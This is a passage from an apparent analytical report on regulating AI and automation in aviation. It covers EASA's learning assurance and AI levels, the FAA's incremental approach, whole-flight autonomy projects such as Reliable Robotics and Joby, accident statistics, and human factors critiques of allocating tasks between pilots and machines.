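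EASA also asks for data that are both complete and representative, two requirements that are in tension. Data are complete if they cover the whole domain, and representative if their distribution matches the one in service. A set with equal numbers of images in every box would be complete but unrepresentative. Images from a year of ordinary flights would probably be representative but leave parts of the domain uncovered. Drawing on MLEAP, an EU research project on approving machine learning, EASA says that judging completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work.

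The trillion would measure how much data a developer needs only if every combination could occur, ten intervals were neither too coarse nor too fine, and performance in one box were no evidence about performance in the next. Many combinations are physically impossible, such as dense fog with 20 kilometres of visibility. Behaviour often changes gradually, so a good result with the sun at 30 degrees is some evidence about 35. The number of necessary tests can also be far smaller if failures depend on only two conditions at a time, because about 120 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values across 12 inputs with ten intervals each.

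Each of these savings depends on a claim about the component that needs its own evidence. Neural networks can change their answer abruptly after a small change in an image, so a developer cannot assume that neighbouring cases behave alike. The named parameters also do not describe the whole input. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. The third premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that each additional condition can add a great deal of work, and the developer has to show that it adds less.

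### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces line-by-line tracing with *learning assurance*, the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and remain reliable when those inputs vary or contain noise.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each layer against the corresponding requirements. EASA adapts this into a W, with one V for producing a trained model and another for putting it on the aircraft. For the runway camera, the steps would be roughly as follows:

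1. *Requirements.* The developer sets the accuracy, security and monitoring requirements, defines the ODD, and specifies the origin, resolution and labelling quality of the images.
2. *Data management.* The team collects images, marks the runway in each one and divides them into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share a single image with the other two.
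3. *Learning management.* Before formal training, the team chooses the type of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error and the acceptable levels of performance and stability.
4. *Training.* The algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set, and the team uses the validation set to compare versions and settings.
5. *Verification of the learning process.* The team runs the trained model on the test set and checks whether it meets the levels from step 3.
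6. *Implementation.* Engineers convert it into the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Rounding its weights to save memory, for example, can change its answers.
7. *Verification of the inference model.* The team repeats the tests on the converted model and integrates it with the conventional software around it.
8. *Final checks.* The developer confirms that the data suited their purpose and that the component meets the requirements from step 1.

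Learning assurance is highly iterative, and it can narrow a remit during development even if nobody planned that. If the camera performs badly in low sun, the developer can collect more low-sun images and train again, or remove low sun from the learned component's ODD, which EASA allows to be smaller than the whole system's. Something else must then handle low sun, or the system's ODD must shrink too.

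EASA also wants applicants to quantify the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance in development and the performance they can guarantee in operation. Statistical learning theory offers ways to bound this gap, starting with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work in 1971. Their bounds loosen as the range of functions a model could learn becomes richer, so the same amount of training data gives a weaker guarantee for a large, flexible model.

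A separate test set gives a simpler bound, using the same arithmetic as the flight hours. If a fixed model makes no errors on n independent test images, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million images without an error would therefore put the rate below one in a million. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one error in a million images would still mean an error about every nine hours. The designers would have to compare successive images or add another sensor. They could not just multiply the error probabilities of successive images, because whatever causes an error in one image may still be there in the next.

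EASA points out that such figures are averages. A model that errs on 0.1% of images might err at random or fail every time at one airport that supplies 0.1% of the data. More data can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the developer's knowledge, including parts of the domain missing from the data. More data cannot remove *aleatory* uncertainty, such as sensor noise, and EASA expects applicants to assess how this uncertainty affects the whole system.

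### Authority, severity and the amount of evidence

A cap on an AI system's authority limits the damage it can do even when the evidence for its reliability was wrong. Suppose a system may change the aircraft's altitude by up to 200 feet without the pilot's approval, and conventional software enforces the limit. In airspace where aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, one error can use up at most a fifth of the separation, whatever its cause. The limit has to apply to the total change in altitude, because five successive descents of 200 feet would use up all the separation.

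The cap limits only the harm that the system causes by acting, not the harm from bad advice that a person follows or from a missed warning. It can also remove the system's benefit. A terrain-avoidance system limited to gentle climbs would be unlikely to throw passengers out of their seats, but the aircraft might not clear the ridge.

Authority also affects how much evidence a developer must supply, because it influences the AI level and how severe a failure would be. EASA requires a full trustworthiness analysis of every application, covering safety, security and ethics. It then adjusts the depth of the other work, including learning assurance and human factors, to the assurance level and the AI level. For components at a low assurance level, EASA may tolerate some overlap between the test data and the training data. A higher AI level mainly adds work on the human side. For example, EASA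 expects stricter measures against the loss of crew skills at Level 2B than at Level 2A.

The same runway camera would therefore have to meet less demanding requirements if it only highlighted the runway on a display than if it guided an automatic landing. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also considers how much approved organisations rely on the software tools they use. A tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people use that output unchecked in safety-related work.

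EASA currently excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels, so a developer cannot get approval at those levels by supplying more of the same evidence. EASA says that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet, and that it will revisit the limit with experience. Industry standards are also unfinished. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected the first versions of ED-324 and ARP6983, which will set out a process for certifying AI in aviation products, to appear later that year.

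### Handing over at the boundary

Even a well-tested component will sometimes meet conditions outside its domain, because a sensor fails or the weather changes. EASA expects monitoring that detects this and functions that keep the operation safe afterwards. Checking a few numerical inputs against their limits is easy, but checking images is much harder, so EASA suggests a separate statistical detector that estimates whether an image resembles the data in the domain.

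Detectors like this can raise far more false alarms than true ones when the events they look for are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 lies outside the domain, and the detector catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of ordinary images. In a million images, it would raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A crew that received all of them would soon learn to ignore them. Requiring several alarms in a row would help but would delay the warning.

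A safe handover therefore requires enough time and a working fallback as well as knowledge of the boundary. The fallback may be a pilot who is ready to take control or a runtime monitor that switches to simpler software. The FAA asks why, if the backup software can guarantee safe performance, it is not the primary system. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but less capable. For example, it may be able to hold a steady climb away from the ground but not complete the landing. That answer holds only where a simple action is safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight must keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

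### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and a research plan, but no scale like EASA's AI levels. The FAA wants to use existing rules wherever they are adequate. It would treat the relationship between pilots and automation as an ordinary human factors matter unless AI introduces a risk that other automation would not.

The FAA plans to introduce AI gradually, gaining experience with lower-risk uses before it allows more critical ones. In larger aircraft, it suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor. It also relies on the *safety continuum*, its term for the idea that society accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others. Experimental aircraft and small drones can serve as early trials. The FAA says assurance level D may be enough on a small drone even for systems that could cause a loss of control, though such systems would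 need far more rigour on an airliner.

EASA's first rule proposal similarly allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). But EASA's levels are based on how much a person still decides, while the FAA's continuum is based on who would be hurt if the system failed. The FAA might therefore approve a learned system with complete control of a small drone before one with a modest role in an airliner's landing. Its case for starting small is largely about consequences, and only secondarily about the number of functions a system performs.

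The FAA also distinguishes *learned AI*, which does not change after training, from *learning AI*, which keeps adapting in service. A manufacturer can assess a learned system before use and then monitor it like other equipment. The manufacturer may train an improved version on data collected in service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. A learning system has no fixed version to assess, so the assurance would have to cover how it learns. The system might learn something that is false, or true only locally, and become less safe than when it was approved.

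Both agencies concentrate on frozen models. EASA asks applicants to confirm that a system cannot learn in operation and says it will not accept one that can. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected systems that learn in operation to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. Freezing a model does not make its remit narrow, and a frozen model can still become outdated. If an airport installs new runway lights, for example, the camera's model will not change but may become less accurate.

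The FAA also makes it a principle to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a person. It argues that describing AI in human terms obscures who is responsible, since accountability can rest with a designer or maintainer but not with a program. It adds that such language suggests to pilots that the system will fail in human ways and that they can reason with it. The roadmap therefore states that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions".

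EASA, by contrast, describes human-AI teaming and a virtual co-pilot that can renegotiate tasks. The two agencies differ less in practice than in wording, because EASA also keeps people accountable at Levels 1 and 2. Still, the FAA's warning is relevant to remits. A pilot's licence does not list every situation its holder may face, because examiners presume that someone who flies well in the test will show ordinary sense elsewhere. People who think of a system as a colleague may presume the same of it, without evidence about the unlisted situations.

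The FAA sets criteria for individual projects through issue papers, which it can tailor to each design. It planned a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo for late 2024, and one or more position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which would set out more general ways to comply.

### How far each premise reaches

The argument from coverage is the only one of the five that directly favours a short list of functions and conditions, since each addition can multiply the combinations a developer must consider. Its strength depends on how the designers build the system. If 12 inputs all feed one learned component, and each input is divided into ten intervals, there are a trillion combinations. If three separate components use four inputs each, there are 10,000 combinations per component, or 30,000 altogether. The designers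 would still have to show that the components do not interfere with one another, but the combined system could have a wide remit. The argument therefore supports narrow components much more strongly than it supports a narrow system.

The need for traceability is a reason to be careful with machine learning whether a system's remit is narrow or broad. A network that does one small job is as opaque as one that does several, and a conventional program that flies an entire route can be fully traceable. Someone concerned only with traceability would restrict where designers use learned components but would not object to automating the whole flight with ordinary software.

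The arguments from testing and from limited authority both support limiting the harm a system can cause. They would rule out a single-function learned component that could put an airliner into a dive near the ground, but would allow a system that answered questions on any subject, provided nobody relied on its answers for anything dangerous. That condition is hard to enforce on a flight deck, where pilots may have little time to check an answer, so a broad adviser with no authority may be riskier than its formal remit implies.

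The premise about handover is the most favourable to a wide remit. If a monitor reliably detects problems and a safe fallback is always available, the AI could perform many functions without anyone verifying each in full. This may be realistic for a small drone that can land in an empty field. But for an airliner in the last seconds of an approach, the monitor and the fallback would have to be nearly as dependable as the system they protect, so the first premise would apply to them too.

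All five premises concern what can go wrong when a machine does the work, so the argument leaves out what goes wrong when people do it. The regulators' usual benchmark doesn't provide that comparison either. EASA requires a learned system to be at least as safe as an equivalent system built by traditional methods, but many jobs on the flight deck have no such equivalent because a pilot does them. In its 2026 paper, EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. A narrow remit that excluded one of those applications would allow accidents that the application would have prevented, and the argument as it stands weighs none of these against the remit's benefits.

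## The case for automating the whole flight

People who want to automate a flight from gate to gate start with the accidents to which crews already contribute. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), states that human error is implicated in up to 80% of accidents. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation gives estimates of 70 to 90% for accidents involving complex aircraft systems. Holbrook and colleagues also quote Uber, which was then planning a network of air taxis, as concluding that operators would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

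Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, automates the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft. It expects its always-on autopilot to reduce two of the most common causes of fatal accidents: loss of control and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The company's chief executive, Robert Rose, told the NBAA, the US business aviation association, that the system rejects any flight plan that would intersect terrain. Designers of a system responsible for the whole flight must make it avoid terrain because they cannot leave that to the crew, as they can with a basic altitude hold.

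Another argument for a single system is that it needs fewer handovers between pilot and machine. Most traditional autopilots cannot taxi, take off or land, and the FAA uses the term "continuous autopilot engagement" to distinguish Reliable's system from them, according to AIN (2023). The pilot has to hand control to an ordinary autopilot after take-off and take it back before landing. Separate narrow systems for taxiing, climb, cruise and approach would add more handovers, and at each one the pilot could misunderstand which functions the machine is controlling. A single system still has internal boundaries between its programs, but engineers can test those before the aircraft enters service. They cannot test every way a tired pilot might misread a display.

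Pilots can also fall ill. In an airliner the second pilot takes over, but most Caravans carry only one. If that pilot is incapacitated, a system that could hold altitude but not land would only delay the accident. Garmin's Autoland already lands some small aircraft in an emergency, and whole-flight automation would make that ability part of every flight. All these arguments are strongest for aircraft with a single pilot. Rose says Reliable's own cargo subsidiary flies single-engine aircraft with one pilot, and that many of its flights are at night or on instruments.

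### Projects and their status

Each developer in the table below automates many functions for a particular kind of operation rather than building an all-encompassing system. Most keep a person in charge of some of those functions.

| Developer and aircraft | Functions | Person's role | Operating limits | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Robotics, Cessna 208B | Taxi, take-off, cruise, landing, avoiding traffic | Remote pilot supervises and can intervene | Cargo, on planned routes from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and Durango | FAA has accepted the certification plans; test flights under way |
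| Joby, Cessna 208 | Taxi, take-off, cruise, approach, landing | Ground pilot is in charge and talks to controllers; safety pilot aboard | Demonstrations at selected US airports | Test flights |
| Merlin, several aircraft | Take-off to touchdown, radio communication | Smaller crew on the C-130J | None announced in detail | Software reviews in New Zealand; C-130J design review complete |
| Zipline, delivery drones | Whole delivery flight, including most faults | One pilot monitors several aircraft | Deliveries up to about 50 miles | Commercial service |

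Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody aboard on 21 November 2023. Aviation Week reported that the aircraft taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed in about 12 minutes, while a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away and observers watched from the ground. But the company intends its first certified version to work alongside a single pilot on board, according to FLYING Magazine. Rose told AIN (2024) that in the longer run he expects a mix of pilots in the air and on the ground.

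The FAA has accepted Reliable's certification plans, so they agree on how the company will show compliance, but the FAA has not yet found that the system complies. DroneXL (2026) reports that the company is aiming for certification in 2028 and predicts that this will slip to early 2029. The US military has already judged the uncrewed system airworthy for its own operations.

In the meantime, Reliable is flying under a federal programme whose eight projects gather data for future FAA rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) gave August 2026 as the expected start, but the flights began in October at Albuquerque's main airport. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, describes it as a joint civil and military airport in Class C airspace, where aircraft must be in radio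 contact with controllers. The programme runs for three years and may allow commercial cargo flights before certification. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard the demonstration, so the flight is weak evidence about flying without one.

Joby's converted Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States in September 2026 without control inputs from the safety pilot, according to Ryan (2026) in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. Case, in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, adds that this was the total for many stages of a month-long tour. A pilot on the ground, sometimes more than 2,300 miles away, remained in charge, spoke to air traffic control and could update the flight plan. The aircraft flew around thunderstorms, but this does not show that the software initiated the detours.

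Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in those hours, the rule of three from the previous section would support a claim of only about one failure in 267 hours. Rose says the goal for a certifiable system is one failure in 100 million hours.

Merlin, a Boston company, is working towards civil certification in New Zealand. On 6 August, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and automated communication system had reached Stage of Involvement 3. The company describes this stage as a review confirming that engineers have tested the software against its requirements. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority carried out the review in coordination with the FAA. Later that month, Merlin (2026) said the same milestone covered its "full flight autonomy system", which sounds broader than the two components it first announced.

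The later announcement concerned a different approval, New Zealand's certification of Merlin as an aircraft design organisation, which lets the company's own engineers approve certain design changes. *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) also reports this power. The certificate is evidence about the company's engineers and procedures, and does not permit any aircraft to fly itself.

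Merlin is adapting the C-130J transport for US Special Operations Command so that it can fly with smaller crews. The company announced on 4 June that it had completed the critical design review (Singsit, 2026, *Merlin, USSOCOM complete CDR for C-130J autonomy programme*). Integration, ground tests and demonstrations from take-off to landing come after that review (Airforce Technology, *Merlin advances C-130J autonomy programme with successful PDR*).

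Zipline already uses small drones commercially to carry medical supplies and other goods. Its director of maintenance and airworthiness, Jon Hanlon, told the NBAA that the aircraft handles exceptions itself through predefined responses. The monitoring pilot steps in for matters beyond the individual aircraft, such as a change in the weather. One pilot could watch up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 overseas. This fits the FAA's safety continuum.

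### Whole-flight automation without machine learning

Rose told the NBAA, "We don't use AI on the airplane." Reliable uses conventional algorithms, and the NBAA says machine learning can inform their development on the ground. Hanlon similarly expects a fixed set of code, developed with help from machine learning, to match or exceed human performance. Reliable's aircraft therefore largely avoids the objection that engineers cannot trace a learned component back to its requirements. EASA's AI levels grade only AI-based systems, so they would not apply to the aircraft even with nobody on board.

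Merlin uses machine learning to process the natural language of radio calls. The company says it has agreed with the New Zealand authority on an issue paper about this use, which sets out the certification approach and the evidence Merlin must supply. Judging whether that evidence is good enough is a later step.

Conventional software may handle most of a flight and still leave radio communication, which is hard to automate without AI. Flying a published route involves quantities that engineers can specify, such as speed and position. Controllers have accents, talk over one another and depart from standard phrases, and people who understand them cannot fully write down how they do it. Joby leaves the radio to its ground pilot. A developer who wants to remove that pilot must either automate speech, probably with a learned component, or persuade air traffic control to send instructions as data.

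### Oversight at Level 3

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight for Level 3 systems in EASA's Proposed Issue 03. Under *remote oversight*, a person at a distance intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. EASA designed both to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

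A person has less to do under remote oversight than under Reliable's present arrangement, in which an operator monitors the flight and can intervene. Remote oversight also depends on the system detecting its own problems. If a faulty sensor gives a plausible but wrong altitude, the system may not raise an alert and the remote operator may never look. EASA warns in its September 2026 conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

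Delegated oversight depends on the second system being independent of the first. Suppose the main system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the oversight system misses one such failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, a dangerous failure goes uncorrected once in 100 million hours, assuming the oversight system can always fix what it detects. But suppose 1% of the main system's failures also disable the oversight system, perhaps because both use the same position data. The rate then rises to about one in nine million hours, and making the oversight system more accurate will barely reduce it. Developers would have to separate the two systems' sensors, software and training data, which may be expensive on a small aircraft.

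The proposal also favours automation more directly. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA proposes that an applicant who demonstrates a *net safety benefit* could have the required assurance level lowered by one, for example from level C to level D. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. It could not grant the reduction for the most catastrophic failure conditions or let the level fall below a set floor.

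Under these limits, the credit would be unavailable where the developer of a whole-flight system most wanted relief, because a system that controls an airliner all the way to the runway can cause a catastrophe. The credit would be more useful for something like a learned warning system, where failure does less harm and success might prevent an accident.

EASA also allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data in real conditions. While the crew fly, for instance, the system could calculate what it would do. This would show where the system and the crew disagree, but not what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the system. An applicant claiming a net benefit for a system that replaces a crew has to estimate both the accidents the system would prevent and the accidents the crew would have prevented.

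### What accident statistics omit

Investigators study almost every serious accident, but hardly anyone records the failures that crews correct. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with how analysts in the Second World War plotted the bullet holes on returning bombers to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in the places where the returning bombers had no holes had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they leave out the flights that ended safely.

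Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, roughly one in 629,000 flights. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. Holbrook and colleagues also cite a government and industry working group's finding that crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of flights, which would be about 49 million flights over the decade. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American pilots' union, combines these figures in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) and concludes that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. Holbrook and Null present the same comparison.

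The ratio is easy to misread because it compares interventions with accidents, and most malfunctions would not have ended in an accident even if the crew had ignored them. It also applies an 80% figure for aviation generally to a decade of jet flights. It does give a break-even point, since crews prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to if more than about one intervention in 157,000 averted an accident.

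Even that does not settle whether to replace crews, because a machine might handle many of the same malfunctions. Suppose one malfunction in 10,000 would have become an accident if the crew had not intervened. Crews would then have averted about 4,900 accidents. A replacement that eliminated all 310 error-related accidents, and caused none of its own, would still need to prevent about 94% of those 4,900 to keep the total from rising. At one in 1,000, it would need to prevent more than 99%. At one in 200,000, crews would have averted only 244 accidents, and the total would fall even if the replacement prevented none of them.

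The crew-error argument depends on how many accidents crews avert, and Kramer, reporting on a joint NASA and FAA experiment, writes that little or no quantitative data exists on this. In the experiment, airline crews flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator, with separate groups flying as two pilots, as a reduced crew or as a single pilot. They faced routine flying and six kinds of abnormal event, including a hydraulic leak. According to Werfelman (2018), the researchers concluded that human adaptability was critical to safe recovery, even when one pilot flew alone. But no group flew without a pilot, so the experiment cannot show how a whole-flight system would have handled the same leak.

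Holbrook and colleagues looked for evidence of human contributions in ordinary operations. They interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers about how they anticipate, monitor and respond to disturbances, then searched flight records for signs of the same behaviour. In one flight, the crew reset the selected speed in time to avoid flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and in another, the crew slowed the descent. Neither flight would appear in an accident database. Pilots and controllers also said they seldom report such actions, because they regard them as part of the job.

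The NASA report also draws on a study by Stewart and others of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% fully complied with the published arrival procedures, which meant staying within 300 feet of each altitude restriction and within a mile of the route's centreline. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instruction, and some may have flown imprecisely. A developer who automates the procedure as written would reproduce what a small minority of flights do, without knowing which deviations were necessary.

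Holbrook and colleagues call any safety prediction for autonomous flight "incomplete and inherently suspect" if it is made without understanding what humans contribute. They are criticizing the evidence, which leaves open whether automation would be safer. They add that the same understanding could help engineers design machines that do what good crews do.

Monitoring errors, confusion about which mode the automation is in, and unexpected automation behaviour have been "oversimplified as 'pilot error'", according to the Flight Safety Foundation article. Supporters of whole-flight automation can argue that these errors come from dividing the work between pilots and automation, and would disappear if the work were no longer divided. Opponents can argue that the errors show how badly designers predict what a flight will require, and both explanations could be right about the same accident.

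### Pilots' associations and the developers' reply

ALPA reads the figures as showing that "pilots cause safety every day". It wants the industry to learn from what goes right, and believes a safety case built only on accidents misses most of what pilots do.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, was less defensive in its 2025 position on AI. It treats AI as potentially "an advantageous and successful addition" to aviation, provided that politicians or regulators first address three urgent challenges. It particularly emphasises data. Pilots agree to the recording of flight data on the condition that airlines use it only for safety monitoring and investigation, keep it confidential, and don't share it outside the monitoring programme without further consent. A developer training a system on what crews do well would want much the same records.

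The developers do not answer the NASA figures directly, but their arguments suggest a reply. Jets with two pilots have an extremely good record, but Reliable proposes to automate flights that one pilot makes alone at night. ALPA's ratio comes from worldwide jet operations, so it is of little use for judging those flights. Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, also denies that it is removing human judgement. Its policy manager, David Oord, told the NBAA that automation would take over routine duties so that a person on the ground, supervising up to three aircraft, could concentrate on higher-level decisions.

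The point about single-pilot flying is sound and narrows the developers' case considerably, because evidence that automation makes a lone pilot's cargo flight safer would not show that it could replace two pilots in an airliner. Oord's point depends on whether someone watching three aircraft can make a good decision about one of them at short notice. Rose has also argued that automated flight "is happening regardless", which may be true but has no bearing on whether it is safe.

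### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that asked a wider group about AI at work: 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. About 81% of respondents were men, 77.5% were senior professionals and 17.3% worked in regulation. They rated eight hypothetical scenarios from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance, and EASA averaged the three ratings.

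| Scenario | Average | One of the component scores |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 | Comfort 5.17, the highest in the survey |
| Teaming with an AI-based system | 4.71 | Trust 4.59 |
| Assigning airline crew to flights | 4.56 | Acceptance 4.20 |
| Starting a go-around automatically | 4.46 | Acceptance 4.27 |
| Speech recognition in voice communications | 4.43 | Trust 4.11 |
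| Assisting maintenance | 4.36 | Trust 4.19 |
| Monitoring a pilot's physiological data | 4.18 | Trust 3.86 |
| Replacing a controller's role, with a risk of deskilling | Lowest of the eight | Comfort 3.62 |

The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. EASA says in its summary that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but its own count is 171 of 231, or 74%. At least 80% wanted regulation for each scenario where EASA asked about it.

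None of the survey's scenarios involved an aircraft flying a whole route without a pilot, so it did not measure support for that. The closest was the go-around, in which the system takes over during a difficult landing, and respondents were almost evenly balanced about it. They were less comfortable with a system that replaced controllers, because they expected controllers to lose their skills without practice and be unable to recover the situation by hand if the technology failed.

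EASA also asked who should be responsible and accountable for what happens when a person works with an AI-based system. The organisation that deploys the system came first, with 34% for responsibility and 39% for accountability. The end user came last for responsibility, with 13%, and received 6% for accountability.

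## The case against a fixed division of tasks

Many human factors researchers argue that the tasks in a cockpit depend on one another, so moving one to a machine changes the others, and that a list dividing tasks between people and machines cannot show this. They therefore reject an assumption shared by the regulators' case for a narrow remit and the developers' case for automating the whole flight, that a flight is a set of tasks designers can list and assign.

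Nehemiah Jordan raised an early version of the objection in *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems* (1963). To compare a person with a machine at a task, an engineer has to describe the task in terms that apply to both, such as speed or error rate. But once engineers can describe a task that precisely, they can usually build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to favour the machine. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary and not really comparable. A good design combines the consistency of machines with the flexibility of people, so that each makes up for what the other lacks.

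Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that when designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, the operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. Bainbridge also found a logical problem in requiring the operator to check the machine. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

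Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, and the difficulty she identified in checking automation affects some kinds of cockpit automation more than others. A pilot can check an altitude hold by reading an altimeter. A prediction is much harder to check, because no instrument shows what will happen in two minutes.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticise the lists themselves, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that counting who does what misses the main effect of automation, which is to transform the work and force people to adapt their skills and routines. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) add that one part can generally substitute for another only when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. They cite a study of anaesthesia teams given new equipment for monitoring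 patients during heart bypass operations. The equipment created a job that its designers had not assigned to anyone. Before each operation, technicians had to label every channel, zero the sensors and call up a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

### What an approach assistant adds

Pilots try to have the aircraft at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 feet above the airport. If they cannot, the approach is *unstable* and they should go around. Pilots therefore have to predict whether an approach will be stable. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded project on human factors (HF) in aviation, analyses a digital assistant that would use machine learning to make this prediction.

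The assistant has two new tasks, collecting data about the approach and predicting instability. The consortium lists five existing tasks that the prediction would affect: monitoring speed, monitoring track, monitoring the vertical path, announcing the plan to the other pilot and announcing deviations. The table below expands on that analysis. The consortium gives the crew no data to enter, so its middle row assumes an assistant that relies on settings in the aircraft's flight computer.

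| Kind of work | What the assistant adds for the crew |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch the prediction as well as the instruments; judge whether a warning is plausible; notice if the assistant stops working |
| Data entry | Check the runway, wind and landing weight in the flight computer; correct them after a late runway change |
| Coordination | Tell the other pilot about a warning; agree whether to correct the approach or go around |

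Hollnagel and Dekker's account of automation helps explain the data entry. A program accepts a limited set of inputs, so people have to express what they know in that form. Suppose a controller has asked the crew to keep their speed up until five miles from the runway. A pilot can tell a colleague this in a few words, but if the assistant has no field for it, it may flag the high speed as a mistake, and the crew must then explain the warning to each other and dismiss it.

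The SafeTeam Consortium also considers wrong predictions. A false warning could cause an unnecessary go-around, which carries its own risks. If the system fails to warn the crew, they could believe that a deteriorating approach is safe. The consortium proposes training, suitable alert limits or standard terminology for most of the other risks in its example, but its design considerations for false predictions are listed as "To be decided".

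The assistant might prevent enough unstable landings to justify the added work. But a designer who recorded only that the task of predicting had moved from the crew to the machine would conclude that the crew's workload had fallen, when it might not have.

### Conditions for a sound allocation

In a group of linked papers from 2014, Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh examined what an allocation needs besides a capable machine. They worked with five requirements:

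1. Each person or machine can perform each function it holds.
2. Each can perform all of its functions together.
3. The allocation requires only a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. It suits the way the work changes over time.
5. It results from deliberate design decisions.

The Fitts list addresses only the first of these requirements. The approach assistant could meet it by predicting instability more accurately than pilots do, and still fail the others. The pilot who monitors the approach can read the prediction, scan the instruments and answer the radio, but perhaps not all within the same few seconds. Teamwork also takes time. An airliner descending at 750 feet a minute loses 250 feet in the 20 seconds its crew spend discussing a warning, so a warning at 1,000 feet may come too late for much discussion.

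The requirement about changing work is hard to meet because the crew and the assistant tend to run into difficulty at the same time. A late runway change gives the crew more to do and may also make the assistant's data out of date. An assistant that works well on a quiet approach could therefore need the most attention when the crew are busiest. The last requirement rules out the situation Bainbridge described, in which people get tasks only because nobody found a way to automate them.

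### When the machine acts and a person answers for it

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh also identify a mismatch between authority and responsibility, which occurs when a machine has the authority to perform a function but a person remains responsible for the outcome. That person then has to monitor the machine, a task that a simple list of functions does not include.

Suppose an airline allows the approach assistant to start a go-around by itself, while the captain remains responsible for the flight. The captain must judge the assistant's prediction early enough to stop a needless go-around, or to order one that the assistant has missed. If the crew check speed, track and vertical path every ten seconds during a four-minute approach, they make 72 instrument checks. Checking the assistant as often adds 24, an increase of a third. Halving the instrument checks would reduce the total to 60, but would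 leave the crew only 36 instrument checks with which to catch an error by the assistant.

*Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes seven ways for people and systems to work together. At one end of the scale, a person creates the system and owns it as an object. In the middle the two are partners, and at the other end the system is in charge. Control, authority and responsibility largely shift together from the person to the system along this scale. EASA, however, keeps people accountable at Levels 1 and 2 even where the system decides and acts. Giving the system any authority at those levels therefore risks creating a mismatch between authority and responsibility.

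Designers can avoid this problem by limiting the assistant to advice, though the pilots must still evaluate that advice. They can reduce it by giving the captain enough time and information to use a veto. Regulators could also shift responsibility to the airline or manufacturer, and respondents to EASA's survey ranked the deploying organisation well above the end user. This would be fairer to a captain who could not have known that the assistant was wrong, but it would not help the passengers unless somebody else could catch the error in time.

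### Moving tasks during the flight

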